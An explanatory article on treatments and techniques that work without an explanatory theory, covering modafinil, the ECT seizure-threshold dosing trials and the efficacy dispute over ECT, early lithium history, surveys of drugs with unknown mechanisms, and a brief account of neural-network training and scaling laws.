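# Working technologies and treatments that never gained an explanatory theory

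## What it means to work without an explanatory theory

Some treatments and engineering methods have worked reliably for decades. People know a good deal about when they work, but nobody can fully explain why. Doctors treat severe depression by setting off a seizure with an electric current (electroconvulsive therapy), prevent the mood swings of bipolar disorder with lithium salts, relieve pain with paracetamol and make patients unconscious with general anaesthetics. Engineers size pipes for turbulent flow, and choose materials for brakes and bearings, largely from measurements. Deep learning, the method behind current artificial intelligence, is a more recent example.

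The wakefulness drug modafinil is one example. On the label that the FDA, the US drug regulator, publishes for the brand Provigil, the paragraph on mechanism of action opens with "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." The findings that follow do not add up to an explanation. Modafinil blocks the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells, and the drug does not promote wakefulness in mice bred without that protein. These findings make modafinil look similar to amphetamine. But haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, cancels the waking effect of amphetamine in rats but not that of modafinil. Prazosin, which blocks a receptor for adrenaline-like signals, weakens modafinil's effect, yet modafinil does nothing in a standard tissue test for drugs that act on such receptors.

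The instructions for use are far more definite. Cima Labs' *Modafinil tablets, for oral use, C-IV* (2023), the label of an authorised generic version, recommends 200 mg each morning for narcolepsy and adds that 400 mg brings no consistent extra benefit. Blood levels peak after two to four hours and halve about every 15 hours. In patients with cirrhosis, the body clears the drug about 60 percent more slowly and the steady blood level doubles, so patients with severe liver disease take half the dose. Doctors can make that adjustment without knowing how modafinil acts on the brain, because it is based on how the liver processes the drug.

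### Theories, mechanisms and measured rules

An explanatory theory explains why something works and lets people derive how it will behave in cases they have not yet tried. A theory of how heat moves through dough, for instance, would give the baking time for a loaf in a shape nobody has baked. A mechanism is the parts and steps by which a cause produces its effect. In bread, yeast feeds on sugar and gives off gas, and the dough traps the gas and rises. Someone can know this mechanism without being able to calculate how high the loaf will rise.

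An empirical law is a measured regularity that predicts outcomes without explaining why it holds, such as a baker's rule that a one-kilo loaf needs 45 minutes in a certain oven. Philosophers call it a phenomenological law. Engineers use the word "correlation", in a narrower sense than statisticians do, for a formula fitted to measurements and used for design within a stated range. A rule's operating range is the set of conditions under which people have tested it and may rely on it. The baker's rule covers that oven and loaves of roughly that size. Using a rule outside this range is extrapolation.

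Modafinil shows why it matters which patients a treatment has been tested in. The drug is an established treatment for adults with narcolepsy. Teva, which sells it as Provigil, reports a six-week trial in 165 patients aged 5 to 17, of whom 123 took modafinil and 42 a placebo. The drug had no statistically significant advantage in how long the children took to fall asleep in a standard test or in clinicians' ratings of their sleepiness, though a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit. A good theory of the drug might have indicated beforehand whether age makes a difference, but without one, the question had to be tested in a trial.

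### Three different gaps in knowledge

"Nobody knows how it works" can describe three quite different states of affairs.

Scientists still do not know how lithium works. Lewis, in *Mystery Mechanisms*, lists it among the commonly used drugs whose mechanisms are unknown. Electroconvulsive therapy and general anaesthesia are in much the same position. Researchers lack facts about the body that the right experiments could in principle supply.

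Physicists have had the basic equations for turbulence since the nineteenth century, but solving them in full detail for a real pipeline or aircraft usually takes more computing power than designers have, so they use empirical correlations instead. Similarly, the grip of a particular brake pad on a particular disc is hard to derive from the physics of atoms. A trained neural network is perhaps the clearest case, because its owner can print out every number in it and every operation it performs. These cases lack a derivation of the behaviour from the parts, and more facts about the parts may not help produce one.

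Researchers dispute how paracetamol relieves pain, but they know how an overdose damages the liver. The evidence that the drug works therefore comes only from trials, while a known mechanism supports the limit on the dose. If only one of these effects can be explained, it is better to understand the harm.

The distinction affects what users can gain from further explanation. Finding lithium's mechanism might lead to a safer substitute. Restating the known equations of a fluid flow would not help, and a complete account of how paracetamol relieves pain would not change the advice on overdose.

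### How many drugs lack a known mechanism

Published counts of medicines without a known target or mechanism disagree, mostly because they measure different things. The usual unit is the target, the molecule (usually a protein) that a drug binds to in order to produce its benefit. Two influential reviews from the 2000s led people to believe that 7 percent of approved drugs had no known target and that up to 18 percent had no well-defined mechanism.

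Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, looked for the missing targets of approved drugs. They started with 1,382 approved drugs in the DrugBank database, which listed no primary target for 127 of them. They set aside skin preparations, diagnostic agents, drugs that do not act through a protein and a few very large molecules, which left 78. They then compared each drug's chemical structure with those of substances known to bind to any of more than 2,500 targets, and searched the literature for confirmation. For many of these drugs, published papers already contained a plausible target that the database lacked. In the end, 13 drugs, under 1 percent of the original 1,382, still had no target. In a separate worldwide list of 1,431 drugs, the number without a target fell from 352 to 44.

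These low figures still somewhat overstate how much is understood. As the team warns, "demonstrating a target does not demonstrate a mechanism of action." Some accepted targets were also plainly wrong. Pharmacologists had long thought that the anti-nausea drug benzquinamide acted on histamine and muscarinic receptors, but it barely affected either when the team tested it. The team found no reasonable target for some drugs, including metformin, one of the most prescribed drugs in the world. Modafinil would probably count as explained in a survey of this kind, since it binds to a known protein that mice need for the drug to have its effect, but its label lists the mechanism as unknown.

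A larger survey produced a higher figure. In *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets*, Santos, Ursu and colleagues (2016) matched 1,578 of 1,669 drugs to targets, leaving about 90, or 5 percent, unmatched. Where the evidence conflicted, their curators chose the most plausible answer from review articles, so some of the matches are judgement calls. Databases disagreed widely about dronedarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat whose label also gives the mechanism as unknown. One listed 18 proteins as targets and another listed a single potassium channel.

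Some unexplained drugs were approved long after the rise of molecular biology. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2013 and 2023, about 8 percent. For the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the figure was 12 of 424, about 3 percent. They take the difference as a sign that the FDA tolerates more uncertainty. That may be right, but only the FDA had approved 32 of the 49, and companies do not always apply to both agencies, so part of the gap could reflect where companies applied.

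New drugs without a known mechanism keep arriving because the rules allow them and the search methods produce them. According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a company seeking US approval must show that its drug is safe and has some efficacy, but it doesn't need to know the mechanism. A well-understood mechanism may still shorten the middle phase of testing. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues cite an estimate that 37 percent of first-of-their-kind drugs come from screens in which researchers look for a useful effect in cells or animals without choosing a target beforehand.

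Peter Imming, a pharmaceutical chemist, told Lewis that if medicine threw out every drug whose molecular mechanism is unknown, not many would be left. That can still be consistent with a count of just 13 if Imming meant every step from molecule to recovery and the database searches covered only the first. According to the published figures, between 1 and 8 percent of drugs have no credible target or an openly unclear mechanism. The share without an explanatory theory, one from which a pharmacologist could derive a drug's effect in a kind of patient not yet treated with it, must be much larger, but none of these counts measures it.

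### Trials, effect sizes and dose-response curves

When no known mechanism supports a treatment, the case for it rests on trials, which can test whether it works even if nobody understands how. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance either to the treatment or to a comparison group, so any initial differences between the groups, such as in age or severity, are due to chance. The comparison group often receives a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. For a procedure, the equivalent is a sham, in which staff carry out every step except the one being tested. If patients cannot tell which group they are in, hope and natural recovery affect both groups alike, and the remaining difference is due to the treatment.

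Researchers report that difference as an effect size. A common version divides the gap between the two group averages by the spread of individual scores:

d = (average with treatment − average with placebo) / standard deviation

If the scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.5, the average treated patient does better than about 69 percent of the placebo group. Statistical significance means that chance alone would seldom produce a difference so large, and in a big enough trial even a trivial benefit will be significant.

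A dose-response curve plots the size of an effect, or the share of patients who show it, against the dose. It typically has the shape of a flattened S, which pharmacologists describe with the formula

E = Emax × Dⁿ / (ED50ⁿ + Dⁿ)

D is the dose, Emax is the largest effect the drug can produce, ED50 is the dose that produces half of that effect, and n is the steepness of the curve. When n = 1, going from a tenth of the full effect to nine tenths requires an 81-fold increase in dose. When n = 4, it requires only a threefold increase, so a small dosing error matters much more. Modafinil at 200 and 400 mg seems to be on the flat upper part of the curve.

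Harm has its own dose-response curve, usually at higher doses than the curve for benefit. The therapeutic window is the range between the lowest dose that helps and the lowest that does serious harm. Both doses vary from person to person, so doctors often use titration, adjusting the dose step by step according to the patient's response. Doctors can work this way for decades without anyone knowing why the curves lie where they do.

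### How engineers train a neural network

A neural network is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. The input, such as a passage of text coded as numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless.

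Training a language model starts with text in which the next word is hidden. The network's output assigns a probability to each possible word, and the training program computes the loss, a number that is large when the true word got a low probability. Calculus then shows, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The program moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

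new weight = old weight − η × (change in loss per unit change in weight)

The learning rate η sets the step size. The program repeats this step over enormous amounts of text, and engineers check the result on passages they kept out of training. Models meant for conversation or tasks are then trained further, using scores for whole answers instead of the hidden word.

Every step of the recipe is explicit. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network ends up following, though, and no accepted theory lets an engineer derive from the recipe what the network will be able to do. Engineers do have scaling laws, empirical laws that relate a network's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. In the simplest form,

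L = L₀ + a / N^α

where L is the loss, N the number of weights, and L₀, a and α are constants that researchers fit to networks they have already trained. When they use the fitted curve to plan a much larger network, they are extrapolating in exactly the sense defined above.

### What "safe enough" means

No practice discussed here is harmless, so "safe enough" has to mean that people know the harm, can put a bound on it and accept it for the sake of the benefit.

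It is hard to put an upper limit on the risk of harm. In trials of modafinil, 32 people took between 1,000 and 1,600 mg a day, five to eight times the recommended dose, and Teva reports no life-threatening effects among them. This suggests a wide safety margin, the deliberate gap between the expected dose (or load, for a bridge) and the level at which failure is expected. But when n cases produce no bad outcomes, a statistician can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below roughly 3/n, which for 32 people is about 9 percent. After the drug went on sale, fatal overdoses were reported, some with modafinil alone and some with other drugs. A track record, the count of past uses and failures taken as evidence about future ones, becomes informative only after many uses, and only about uses that resemble the past ones.

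Regulators may accept a poorly understood drug for one use but not another. In three placebo-controlled studies, modafinil reduced the symptoms of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder in children and adolescents. Among the 933 patients who took it in that programme, there were three cases of serious rash, including one possible case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare skin reaction that can kill. US regulators have approved modafinil for sleepy adults but not for this disorder. Teva's label gives no reason, though it mentions the rashes in the sentence just before the one on approval. If the rashes were the reason, regulators could decide without knowing how modafinil causes them or how it keeps people awake.

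## Electroconvulsive therapy: dosing by seizure threshold

Doctors now give electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) under anaesthetic, in a course of roughly six to twelve sessions at two or three a week. In Western countries most patients receive it for severe depression, usually after drugs have failed. *Electroconvulsive Therapy for Depression* (Read, Kirsch and McGrath, 2020) puts the number of people treated each year at about a million.

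Electroconvulsive therapy grew out of a theory that was wrong. In the 1930s the Hungarian psychiatrist Ladislas Meduna believed that epilepsy and schizophrenia worked against each other, so he gave patients with schizophrenia camphor, and later a stronger drug, to cause seizures. Ugo Cerletti and Lucio Bini in Rome replaced the drugs with electricity in 1938. Psychiatrists later gave up Meduna's theory but kept the treatment, which turned out to help depression more than schizophrenia.

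### What happens in a session

In 1938, ECT required little more than a bed, a machine and people to hold the patient down. A session now requires an anaesthetist, a psychiatrist and nurses, and most of the steps added since then prevent a specific injury.

The anaesthetist attaches monitors for heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen and injects a short-acting anaesthetic. *Clinical Outcomes and Treatment Characteristics of Seizure Threshold-Titrated Electroconvulsive Therapy* (Anghel, Bacila and colleagues, 2026) describes a Romanian hospital that uses propofol. The first patients had no anaesthetic. A current strong enough to cause a seizure made them unconscious at once, but a weaker one could leave them conscious and terrified.

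Staff then give the patient succinylcholine, which paralyses the muscles for a few minutes and reduces the convulsion to a slight twitching. Before doctors adopted the drug in the 1950s, the convulsion was often violent enough to fracture vertebrae. Paralysed patients cannot breathe, so staff give them oxygen through a mask until they can breathe on their own, which prevents the drop in blood oxygen that early patients suffered. The current makes the jaw clench despite the paralysis, so a rubber block protects the teeth and tongue.

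The psychiatrist then places two electrodes. In bilateral ECT, one goes on each side of the head, usually at the temples. In right unilateral ECT, one goes on the right temple and the other near the top of the head, so that less current reaches the left half of the brain, which handles language in most people. Doctors introduced unilateral placement to reduce memory loss.

Early machines delivered a sine wave, the smooth alternating current of a wall socket. Modern ones send short square pulses of 0.25 to 1 millisecond (Deng, Robins and colleagues, 2024, *How electroconvulsive therapy works in the treatment of depression*). A sine wave keeps current flowing long after it has made the nerve cells fire, while pulses can start a seizure with much less electricity. In the randomised trials that Sackeim (2007) reviews in *The cognitive effects of ECT in community settings*, sine waves caused worse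 short-term memory problems than brief pulses.

The seizure usually lasts about a minute or less. Because the patient hardly moves, staff use an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, to check whether a seizure has happened and whether it has stopped. They may also tighten a cuff around one limb before injecting the succinylcholine, to keep the drug out of that hand or foot so they can time its jerking. Doctors treat a seizure longer than two minutes as dangerous. Afterwards, the patient starts breathing again within minutes, and nurses stay until any confusion clears.

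### Finding the threshold

A patient's seizure threshold is the smallest electrical charge that sets off a full seizure. For decades most doctors ignored it and gave nearly everyone the same large dose, which almost always caused a seizure. In *Seizure Threshold in Electroconvulsive Therapy* (1987), Sackeim, Decina and colleagues measured the threshold in 52 depressed patients in New York.

Their machine passed a constant current of 0.8 amperes in pairs of pulses, one in each direction. The charge is

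charge = current × pairs per second × 2 × pulse width × duration

The first attempt used 20 pairs of 1.5-millisecond pulses over one second, for a charge of 48 millicoulombs (mC). Only 8 of the 52 patients had a seizure. For the others, the team waited at least 40 seconds and tried again with 96 mC, then 168, then 336. All the patients had had a seizure by the fourth attempt. At later sessions, the team lowered the charge until it failed to cause a seizure, to track the threshold through the whole course of treatment.

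The charge needed to trigger a seizure, averaged over each patient's sessions, varied about twelvefold, from 36 to 459 mC. *MRI predictors of seizure threshold* gives a later estimate of a fortyfold range in threshold at the first session. On average, men needed 58 percent more charge than women, older patients needed more than younger ones, and bilateral electrode placement required more than unilateral. These three factors together explained only 47 percent of the variation, so a doctor who set the dose from a formula would often be far off. Sackeim and colleagues estimated that a standard high dose might exceed the threshold of the most sensitive patients by several thousand percent.

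Much of the variation probably comes from the skull and scalp rather than the brain. The skull resists current, and a large part of the charge flows through the scalp from one electrode to the other. A patient with a thick skull may therefore need a large charge at the electrodes for an ordinary amount to reach the brain. This is why the team suspected that the dose relative to the threshold matters more than the absolute dose in millicoulombs.

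The threshold also rose over a course of treatment, by an average of 87 percent with bilateral ECT and 40 percent with unilateral. A unilateral dose initially set at 2.5 times the threshold would therefore be only about 1.8 times the threshold by the end if nobody raised it. In the treatment protocol of *Predicting Retrograde Autobiographical Memory Changes Following Electroconvulsive Therapy*, doctors measure the threshold again at the seventh session and correct the dose.

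### Why a full seizure is not enough

Until the 1980s, most specialists believed that a full seizure was all that mattered and that any charge beyond the threshold added only side effects, so they considered a dose just above the threshold ideal. Experiments that the Swedish psychiatrist Jan-Otto Ottosson published in 1960 gave this view some support. ECT worked less well when lidocaine cut the seizures short, while a stronger stimulus seemed to cause more memory problems without adding any benefit.

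*Effects of electrode placement on the efficacy of titrated, low-dose ECT* (1987), by Sackeim, Decina and colleagues, reports the first rigorous test, which involved the same 52 New York patients. The researchers randomly assigned them to bilateral or right unilateral ECT, both just above the threshold, and the people rating their depression did not know which treatment each patient had received. Seizures lasted about a minute on the EEG in both groups. If the seizure were sufficient, both groups should have recovered equally well, but 70 percent responded to bilateral ECT and only 28 percent to unilateral.

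That trial could not show whether unilateral ECT was a weak treatment or just an underdosed one. Sackeim, Prudic and colleagues (1993), in *Effects of Stimulus Intensity and Electrode Placement*, therefore randomised 96 patients to unilateral or bilateral ECT at one of two doses. In 2000 the group compared three unilateral doses with bilateral ECT in 80 patients. Sackeim, Prudic and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of pulse width and electrode placement on the efficacy*, tested in 90 patients whether "ultrabrief" pulses of 0.3 milliseconds could replace pulses of 1.5 milliseconds. The first three trials counted responders, patients whose depression scores fell substantially. The 2008 figures are for remission, meaning that few symptoms remained.

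| Trial | Placement | Dose relative to threshold | Pulse | Responded or remitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Right unilateral | Just above | Brief | 28% |
| 1987 | Bilateral | Just above | Brief | 70% |
| 1993 | Right unilateral | Just above | Brief | 17% |
| 1993 | Right unilateral | 2.5 times | Brief | 43% |
| 1993 | Bilateral | Just above | Brief | 65% |
| 1993 | Bilateral | 2.5 times | Brief | 63% |
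| 2000 | Right unilateral | 1.5 times | Brief | 35% |
| 2000 | Right unilateral | 2.5 times | Brief | 30% |
| 2000 | Right unilateral | 6 times | Brief | 65% |
| 2000 | Bilateral | 2.5 times | Brief | 65% |
| 2008 | Right unilateral | 6 times | Ultrabrief | 73% |
| 2008 | Right unilateral | 6 times | Brief | 59% |
| 2008 | Bilateral | 2.5 times | Ultrabrief | 35% |
| 2008 | Bilateral | 2.5 times | Brief | 65% |

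Unilateral ECT works about as well as bilateral, but only at a dose far above the seizure threshold. The individual percentages are rough. The 2000 trial had 20 patients in each group, so a response rate of 65 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 41 to 85 percent. But low-dose unilateral ECT did poorly in three separate trials.

Seizure length turned out to be a poor guide to dosing. In *The effects of ECT stimulus dose and electrode placement* (1993), raising the dose made seizures shorter, although other features of the EEG suggested they were more intense. Anghel and colleagues found no consistent link between seizure length and recovery, though they examined only 19 courses of treatment.

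These trials gave psychiatrists an empirical dosing rule that nobody derived from an account of what the current does to the brain. They measure the patient's seizure threshold at the first session and multiply it by a number that depends on electrode placement and pulse width. The protocol in *Predicting Retrograde Autobiographical Memory Changes Following Electroconvulsive Therapy* uses 1.5 times the threshold for bilateral ECT with brief pulses and 5 times for unilateral. With ultrabrief pulses, it uses 3 times for bilateral and 8 times for unilateral.

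The 2008 trial shows that such a rule can easily fail outside the conditions in which it has worked. A dose of 2.5 times the seizure threshold had worked well for bilateral ECT with brief pulses, but only 35 percent of patients remitted with ultrabrief pulses. Psychiatric Times' *Ultrabrief pulse right unilateral ECT* calls this result surprising and notes that another trial had much better results with ultrabrief pulses and a slightly different bilateral placement. The 2008 trial's success with ultrabrief unilateral ECT has not fully held up either. When other researchers pooled the trials comparing the two pulse widths in unilateral ECT, they found brief pulses somewhat more effective.

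US regulators have long capped the output of ECT devices at 576 mC, so a patient whose threshold is above 96 mC cannot receive six times the threshold. The average patient in the 1987 study needed 154 mC. The strength of the current, as distinct from the number and width of the pulses, remains largely untested. Croarkin and Opitz (2024) note in *Advances in precision neuromodulation* that it is "arbitrarily set at 800 or 900 milliamperes", more than a seizure requires.

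### The dispute over whether ECT works

The dosing trials compared one form of ECT with another. To test ECT against a placebo, researchers have used a sham treatment with the anaesthetic but no current. In 2003 the UK ECT Review Group, commissioned by the British health department, pooled six such trials and found an effect size of −0.91 (95 percent confidence interval −1.27 to −0.54), where a negative value means lower depression scores after real ECT. With an effect of that size, the average patient given real ECT is less depressed afterwards than about 82 percent of those given the sham.

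Read and colleagues argue that nobody should draw conclusions from those trials. They found only 11 sham-controlled trials of ECT for depression, all from 1985 or earlier, with an average of 37 patients. The trials averaged 12.3 on a 24-point quality scale that the reviewers devised. Many patients had received ECT before and might have guessed from the lack of a headache or confusion that they were in the sham group. By the reviewers' count, four trials favoured ECT, five found no significant difference and two gave mixed results. They called for an immediate halt to ECT until better trials exist.

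Their reading of the larger trials is somewhat convincing. At Northwick Park hospital in London, 31 patients had real ECT and 31 had sham ECT. The psychiatrist's ratings showed a significant advantage for real ECT, but the nurses' and patients' ratings did not. In a trial of 77 patients in Leicester, ECT did clearly better. But when other researchers combined the data from the two trials, the advantage was significant only in patients who had delusions or whose thoughts had slowed markedly, who made up fewer than half of the total.

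Psychiatrists replied on several grounds. Meechan, Laws and colleagues (2022), in *A critique of narrative reviews of the evidence-base for ECT in depression*, object to counting significant and non-significant trials, because a trial with four patients in each group will almost never reach significance even if ECT works. They pooled the ten trials in an earlier review by Read, leaving out one whose patients mostly did not have depression, and got an effect size of −0.85. They also object that the quality scale marked old trials down for not using rating scales that did not exist yet, and treated missing information as evidence of a fault. Anderson (2021), in *Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) versus sham ECT for depression*, adds that the doctors' main ratings favoured ECT in all 11 trials, significantly so in six. If ECT did nothing, all 11 would favour it by chance about once in 2,000 times.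 But a bias common to all the trials, such as patients guessing their group, could also produce that pattern. Anderson doubts that this bias was large, because in a Scottish audit only about 30 percent of patients had a headache after ECT and 20 percent were confused.

The dosing trials are more relevant to this question than either side's arguments about the old sham trials. In the 1993 trial, every patient had the anaesthetic, the current, a full seizure and whatever hope comes with a dramatic procedure. Yet only 17 percent responded to low-dose unilateral ECT, compared with 65 percent for low-dose bilateral ECT. Placebo effects can hardly account for that gap, because neither group had a sham. Anderson makes a similar point and criticises Read's team for leaving such trials out. The dosing trials also help explain why ECT did no better than the sham in one of the two sham trials that Read's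 team rated highest. That trial used unilateral placement before anyone had systematically measured how far above the seizure threshold the dose has to be for such a treatment.

Anderson concedes that the sham trials offer next to no evidence on ECT's effect after the course ends, and more than half of the responders in the 1993 and 2000 trials relapsed within a year. Read (2021), in *On this month's Round the Corner*, replies that ECT has never beaten a placebo beyond the end of treatment, and that no evidence shows it prevents suicide. He cites a comparison of 14,810 ECT patients with 58,369 others, in which the ECT patients were 1.3 times as likely to kill themselves. The researchers matched the groups for risk, but doctors choose ECT for the patients who worry them most, and medical records may not fully capture that worry. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that ECT causes suicides,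 though it does count against any confident claim that ECT prevents them.

A large new sham trial would help, but doctors who believe in the treatment find it hard to run one. In a Scottish trial in 1978, the researchers gave the sham group real ECT after only two sham sessions, because they thought it wrong to withhold an effective treatment for longer and to anaesthetise people for nothing. The short-term benefit of properly dosed ECT looks well established, but it is less certain how much better ECT works than a sham, and the benefit is short-lived without further treatment.

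### Memory loss and deaths

Shortly after a course of ECT, most patients have trouble retaining new information and have lost some memories of the preceding weeks or months. The dispute is over which of these problems persist. Meechan and colleagues rely on a pooled analysis of 84 studies, in which scores fell on 72 percent of the 24 cognitive measures in the first three days after ECT. After 15 days, none was below its pretreatment level and more than half had improved, perhaps because depression itself impairs concentration.

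Such tests mostly measure attention and the learning of new material, and someone can do well on them after losing the memory of a holiday or a wedding. Sackeim and colleagues followed 347 patients from seven New York hospitals and still found deficits after six months. Patients given bilateral ECT had lost more memories of their own lives than those given unilateral ECT, and patients treated with sine waves had slower reactions. Sackeim spent his career working to improve ECT, which makes this finding harder to dismiss. A doctor quoted by Read lost memories of childhood friends and of training as a psychiatrist. Read also cites one ECT machine manufacturer's warnings of permanent memory loss and permanent brain damage, but Anderson finds no support for the brain damage warning in brain imaging.

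The changes that make ECT work better also tend to make memory worse. According to *Cognitive side-effects of electroconvulsive therapy*, both benefit and side effects increase from ultrabrief unilateral ECT to brief-pulse unilateral to bilateral. Within each kind, a dose further above the threshold does more harm to memory, including long-term memory of the patient's own life. A doctor who lowers the dose to protect memory may therefore make the treatment ineffective.

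Death from electroconvulsive therapy is rare. Tørring and colleagues pooled 15 studies in *The mortality rate of electroconvulsive therapy* (2017) and counted 16 deaths in 766,180 treatments. That is about 2 per 100,000 treatments, or roughly one patient in 5,000 over a course of ten. The seizure briefly strains the heart, and the anaesthetic also carries a small risk. Anghel and colleagues report that doctors in Romania stopped one course because of heart complications in a patient who already had heart disease.

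### Two candidate mechanisms

An explanation of ECT has to account for why, in the dosing trials, one full seizure relieves depression and another of the same length does not. Sackeim and colleagues suggested early on that the rise in seizure threshold was a sign that the brain was strengthening its defences against seizures, and that this might be what relieves depression. The threshold did rise more with bilateral ECT, which worked better, but bilateral ECT might also increase many other things that depend on where the current flows.

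A newer candidate is spreading depolarization, a slow wave in which the nerve cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire intensely and then fall silent for minutes. Ordinary EEG recordings usually miss it. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, Zach Rosenthal and colleagues found such waves in mice in 2025, using optical imaging to watch them sweep across the cortex after an ECT seizure. In patients having routine ECT, they measured blood flow by shining light through the skull and found waves of increased flow after the seizure that resembled those in the mice. The evidence in people is indirect because the researchers measured blood flow rather than the depolarization itself.

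A team in Basel studied these waves in mice in a 2026 preprint, *Electroconvulsive stimulation drives cortical spreading depression dependent immediate early gene expression* ("spreading depression" is an older name for the same kind of wave). The waves moved at about 5 millimetres a minute. They followed just over half of the seizures and took more charge to trigger than the seizures did. If the same is true in people, a stimulus just above the seizure threshold could produce a full seizure without a wave, which is the kind of difference that would help explain the dosing trials' results.

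In about two thirds of the cases with a wave, the wave stayed in one half of the brain. The seizure affected both halves, so the team could compare them within a single animal. Only the half with the wave made more Fos, a protein that nerve cells produce when their connections are changing. The other half looked like the brain of a mouse that had received no current.

eLife published the reviewers' objections alongside the preprint. One reviewer pointed out that Fos also increases after any burst of activity. The same reviewer's more serious objection concerned the period of quiet EEG after a strong seizure, which is one of the better signs that a patient will recover. The Basel team found this quiet more pronounced after seizures with a wave. But when the wave had crossed only one half of the brain, the EEG was equally quiet on both sides, so the seizure may have caused the quiet. The team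 answered that the EEG is then probably picking up signals from the thalamus, deep in the brain, rather than from the silenced cortex. Another reviewer objected that nothing linked the waves to recovery in patients, and that even a correlation would not prove that the waves cause recovery. The team accepts that the link to recovery is an open question and is now studying it in patients.

In *Multifocal Initiation of Spreading Depolarization by Generalized Tonic-Clonic Seizures*, Smirnova, Karan and colleagues (2026) used a drug to set off seizures in awake rats. Every seizure produced a wave of spreading depolarization within 20 to 40 seconds. If every full seizure also produced a wave in people, the wave could not explain why some seizures fail to help. The Basel mice were anaesthetized and stimulated electrically, which may account for the difference between the two studies.

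The other candidate is adenosine, a substance that builds up around nerve cells when they use a lot of energy. *Adenosine as the metabolic common path of rapid antidepressant action* (Licinio and Wong, 2025) describes the main study, which Yue and colleagues published in Nature in 2025. The researchers gave mice a fluorescent sensor for adenosine and saw the level jump in the prefrontal cortex after an ECT seizure. The anaesthetic ketamine, which can relieve depression within hours, produced a similar but longer-lasting surge. In mice bred without one of two adenosine receptors, A1 or A2A, ECT did not increase the time they struggled in a tank of water or restore their taste for sugar, the two standard signs of an antidepressant effect in mice.

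Mice lose the effect when a receptor is removed, which is stronger evidence of cause than anything yet available for spreading depolarization. But how long a mouse keeps swimming is a crude measure of whether a person would recover from depression. Dautan, Camargo and Svenningsson (2026), in *Adenosine surges*, call the model incomplete and point to a conflict with earlier work, in which blocking A2A receptors had an antidepressant effect. Caffeine blocks adenosine receptors, so it should weaken ECT, yet some doctors have given it to patients before ECT to strengthen poor seizures. Licinio and Wong think that a cup of coffee just before treatment might blunt the effect while regular coffee drinking does not, but nobody has tested this in a trial.

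The two candidates may be parts of the same process. A wave of depolarization uses a lot of energy, and cells that run short of energy release adenosine. Researchers could test whether either explains the dosing rule by measuring both in patients randomly assigned to low-dose unilateral or low-dose bilateral ECT. Few ethics committees would allow that now, because earlier trials showed how poorly low-dose unilateral ECT works.

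## Lithium: dosing by blood level

Lithium is the lightest metal, and doctors give it as a salt, usually lithium carbonate. They use it mainly for bipolar disorder, in which periods of mania (extreme energy, little sleep, reckless confidence) alternate with periods of depression. It can end a manic episode within one to three weeks, and people who take it for years have fewer episodes of both kinds. But about twice the effective amount is poisonous, so lithium became a practical drug only after doctors could measure its level in a patient's blood.

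### Cade's guinea pigs and the early poisonings

John Cade, a psychiatrist near Melbourne, suspected that mania came from an excess of some normal body substance, which ought to show up in the urine. He injected patients' urine into guinea pigs and came to believe that urine from manic patients was especially deadly. He wanted to test the uric acid in it, but uric acid hardly dissolves in water, so he used its most soluble salt, lithium urate. The animals became lethargic, and other lithium salts had the same effect. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, calls the ideas behind this work completely false. Fountoulakis (2025), in *The Rise of a Legend*, says the lethargy was probably an early sign of poisoning, since later researchers could reproduce it only with toxic doses.

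Cade took lithium himself for two weeks, noticed no ill effects and began treating patients in March 1948. He published the results the next year, and Schioldann summarizes them in *Cade's clinical trial of lithium*. All ten manic patients improved within days or a couple of weeks. Three of six patients with schizophrenia became quieter, and three patients with depression did not change. Cade had no comparison group, but some of the manic patients had been ill for years, and symptoms returned in those who stopped taking lithium.

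The first of these patients, known as WB, had spent five years in hospital with mania and recovered well enough to go home. In May 1950 he died of lithium poisoning. Cade recorded the cause but never properly reported the death, and he gave up lithium.

Meanwhile, lithium salt substitutes had been poisoning Americans. From 1948, companies sold lithium chloride, which tastes salty, to people avoiding table salt because of heart disease or high blood pressure, under names such as Westsal and Foodsal. In February 1949 Time reported a suspected death in Manhattan, and tremors, blurred vision and unconsciousness among other users. Schioldann's *The lithium toxicity scare* cites two medical papers from that March. One described seven poisonings, two of which had probably contributed to a death, and the other reported a further death. The FDA banned lithium until 1970. Nobody had set a dose for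 these customers, and their low-salt diets increased the risk of poisoning because the kidneys retain lithium when the body is short of sodium.

### The first blood measurements

Edward Trautner, a physiologist in Melbourne, and the psychiatrist Charles Noack gave lithium to 100 patients, starting with Cade's doses. They could quickly check the lithium level in a patient's blood with a new instrument, the flame photometer, which measures the light each element gives off in a flame. They cut the dose or stopped it when signs of poisoning appeared. Nobody died or became seriously ill, and all but one of the more than 30 manic patients improved.

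The average level was about 1.0 millimole per litre (mmol/L). US labels use milliequivalents per litre, which gives the same number for lithium. One patient reached 2.1 mmol/L without any sign of poisoning, so even then the blood level was an imperfect guide to how a given patient would react.

### From a dice throw to a placebo trial

In Denmark, Mogens Schou thought that the Australian reports left too much room for error. With three colleagues, he gave lithium to 38 manic patients, some openly and some in a blinded comparison that switched between lithium and placebo every two weeks. Schou recalls in *My journey with lithium* that he threw a die to decide who got which. In the 1954 results, reported in Lees's *Lithium*, 14 patients clearly improved, 18 possibly did and six did not. Some of the 18 might have recovered anyway. When the 14 who had clearly improved stopped taking lithium,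 their mania soon returned.

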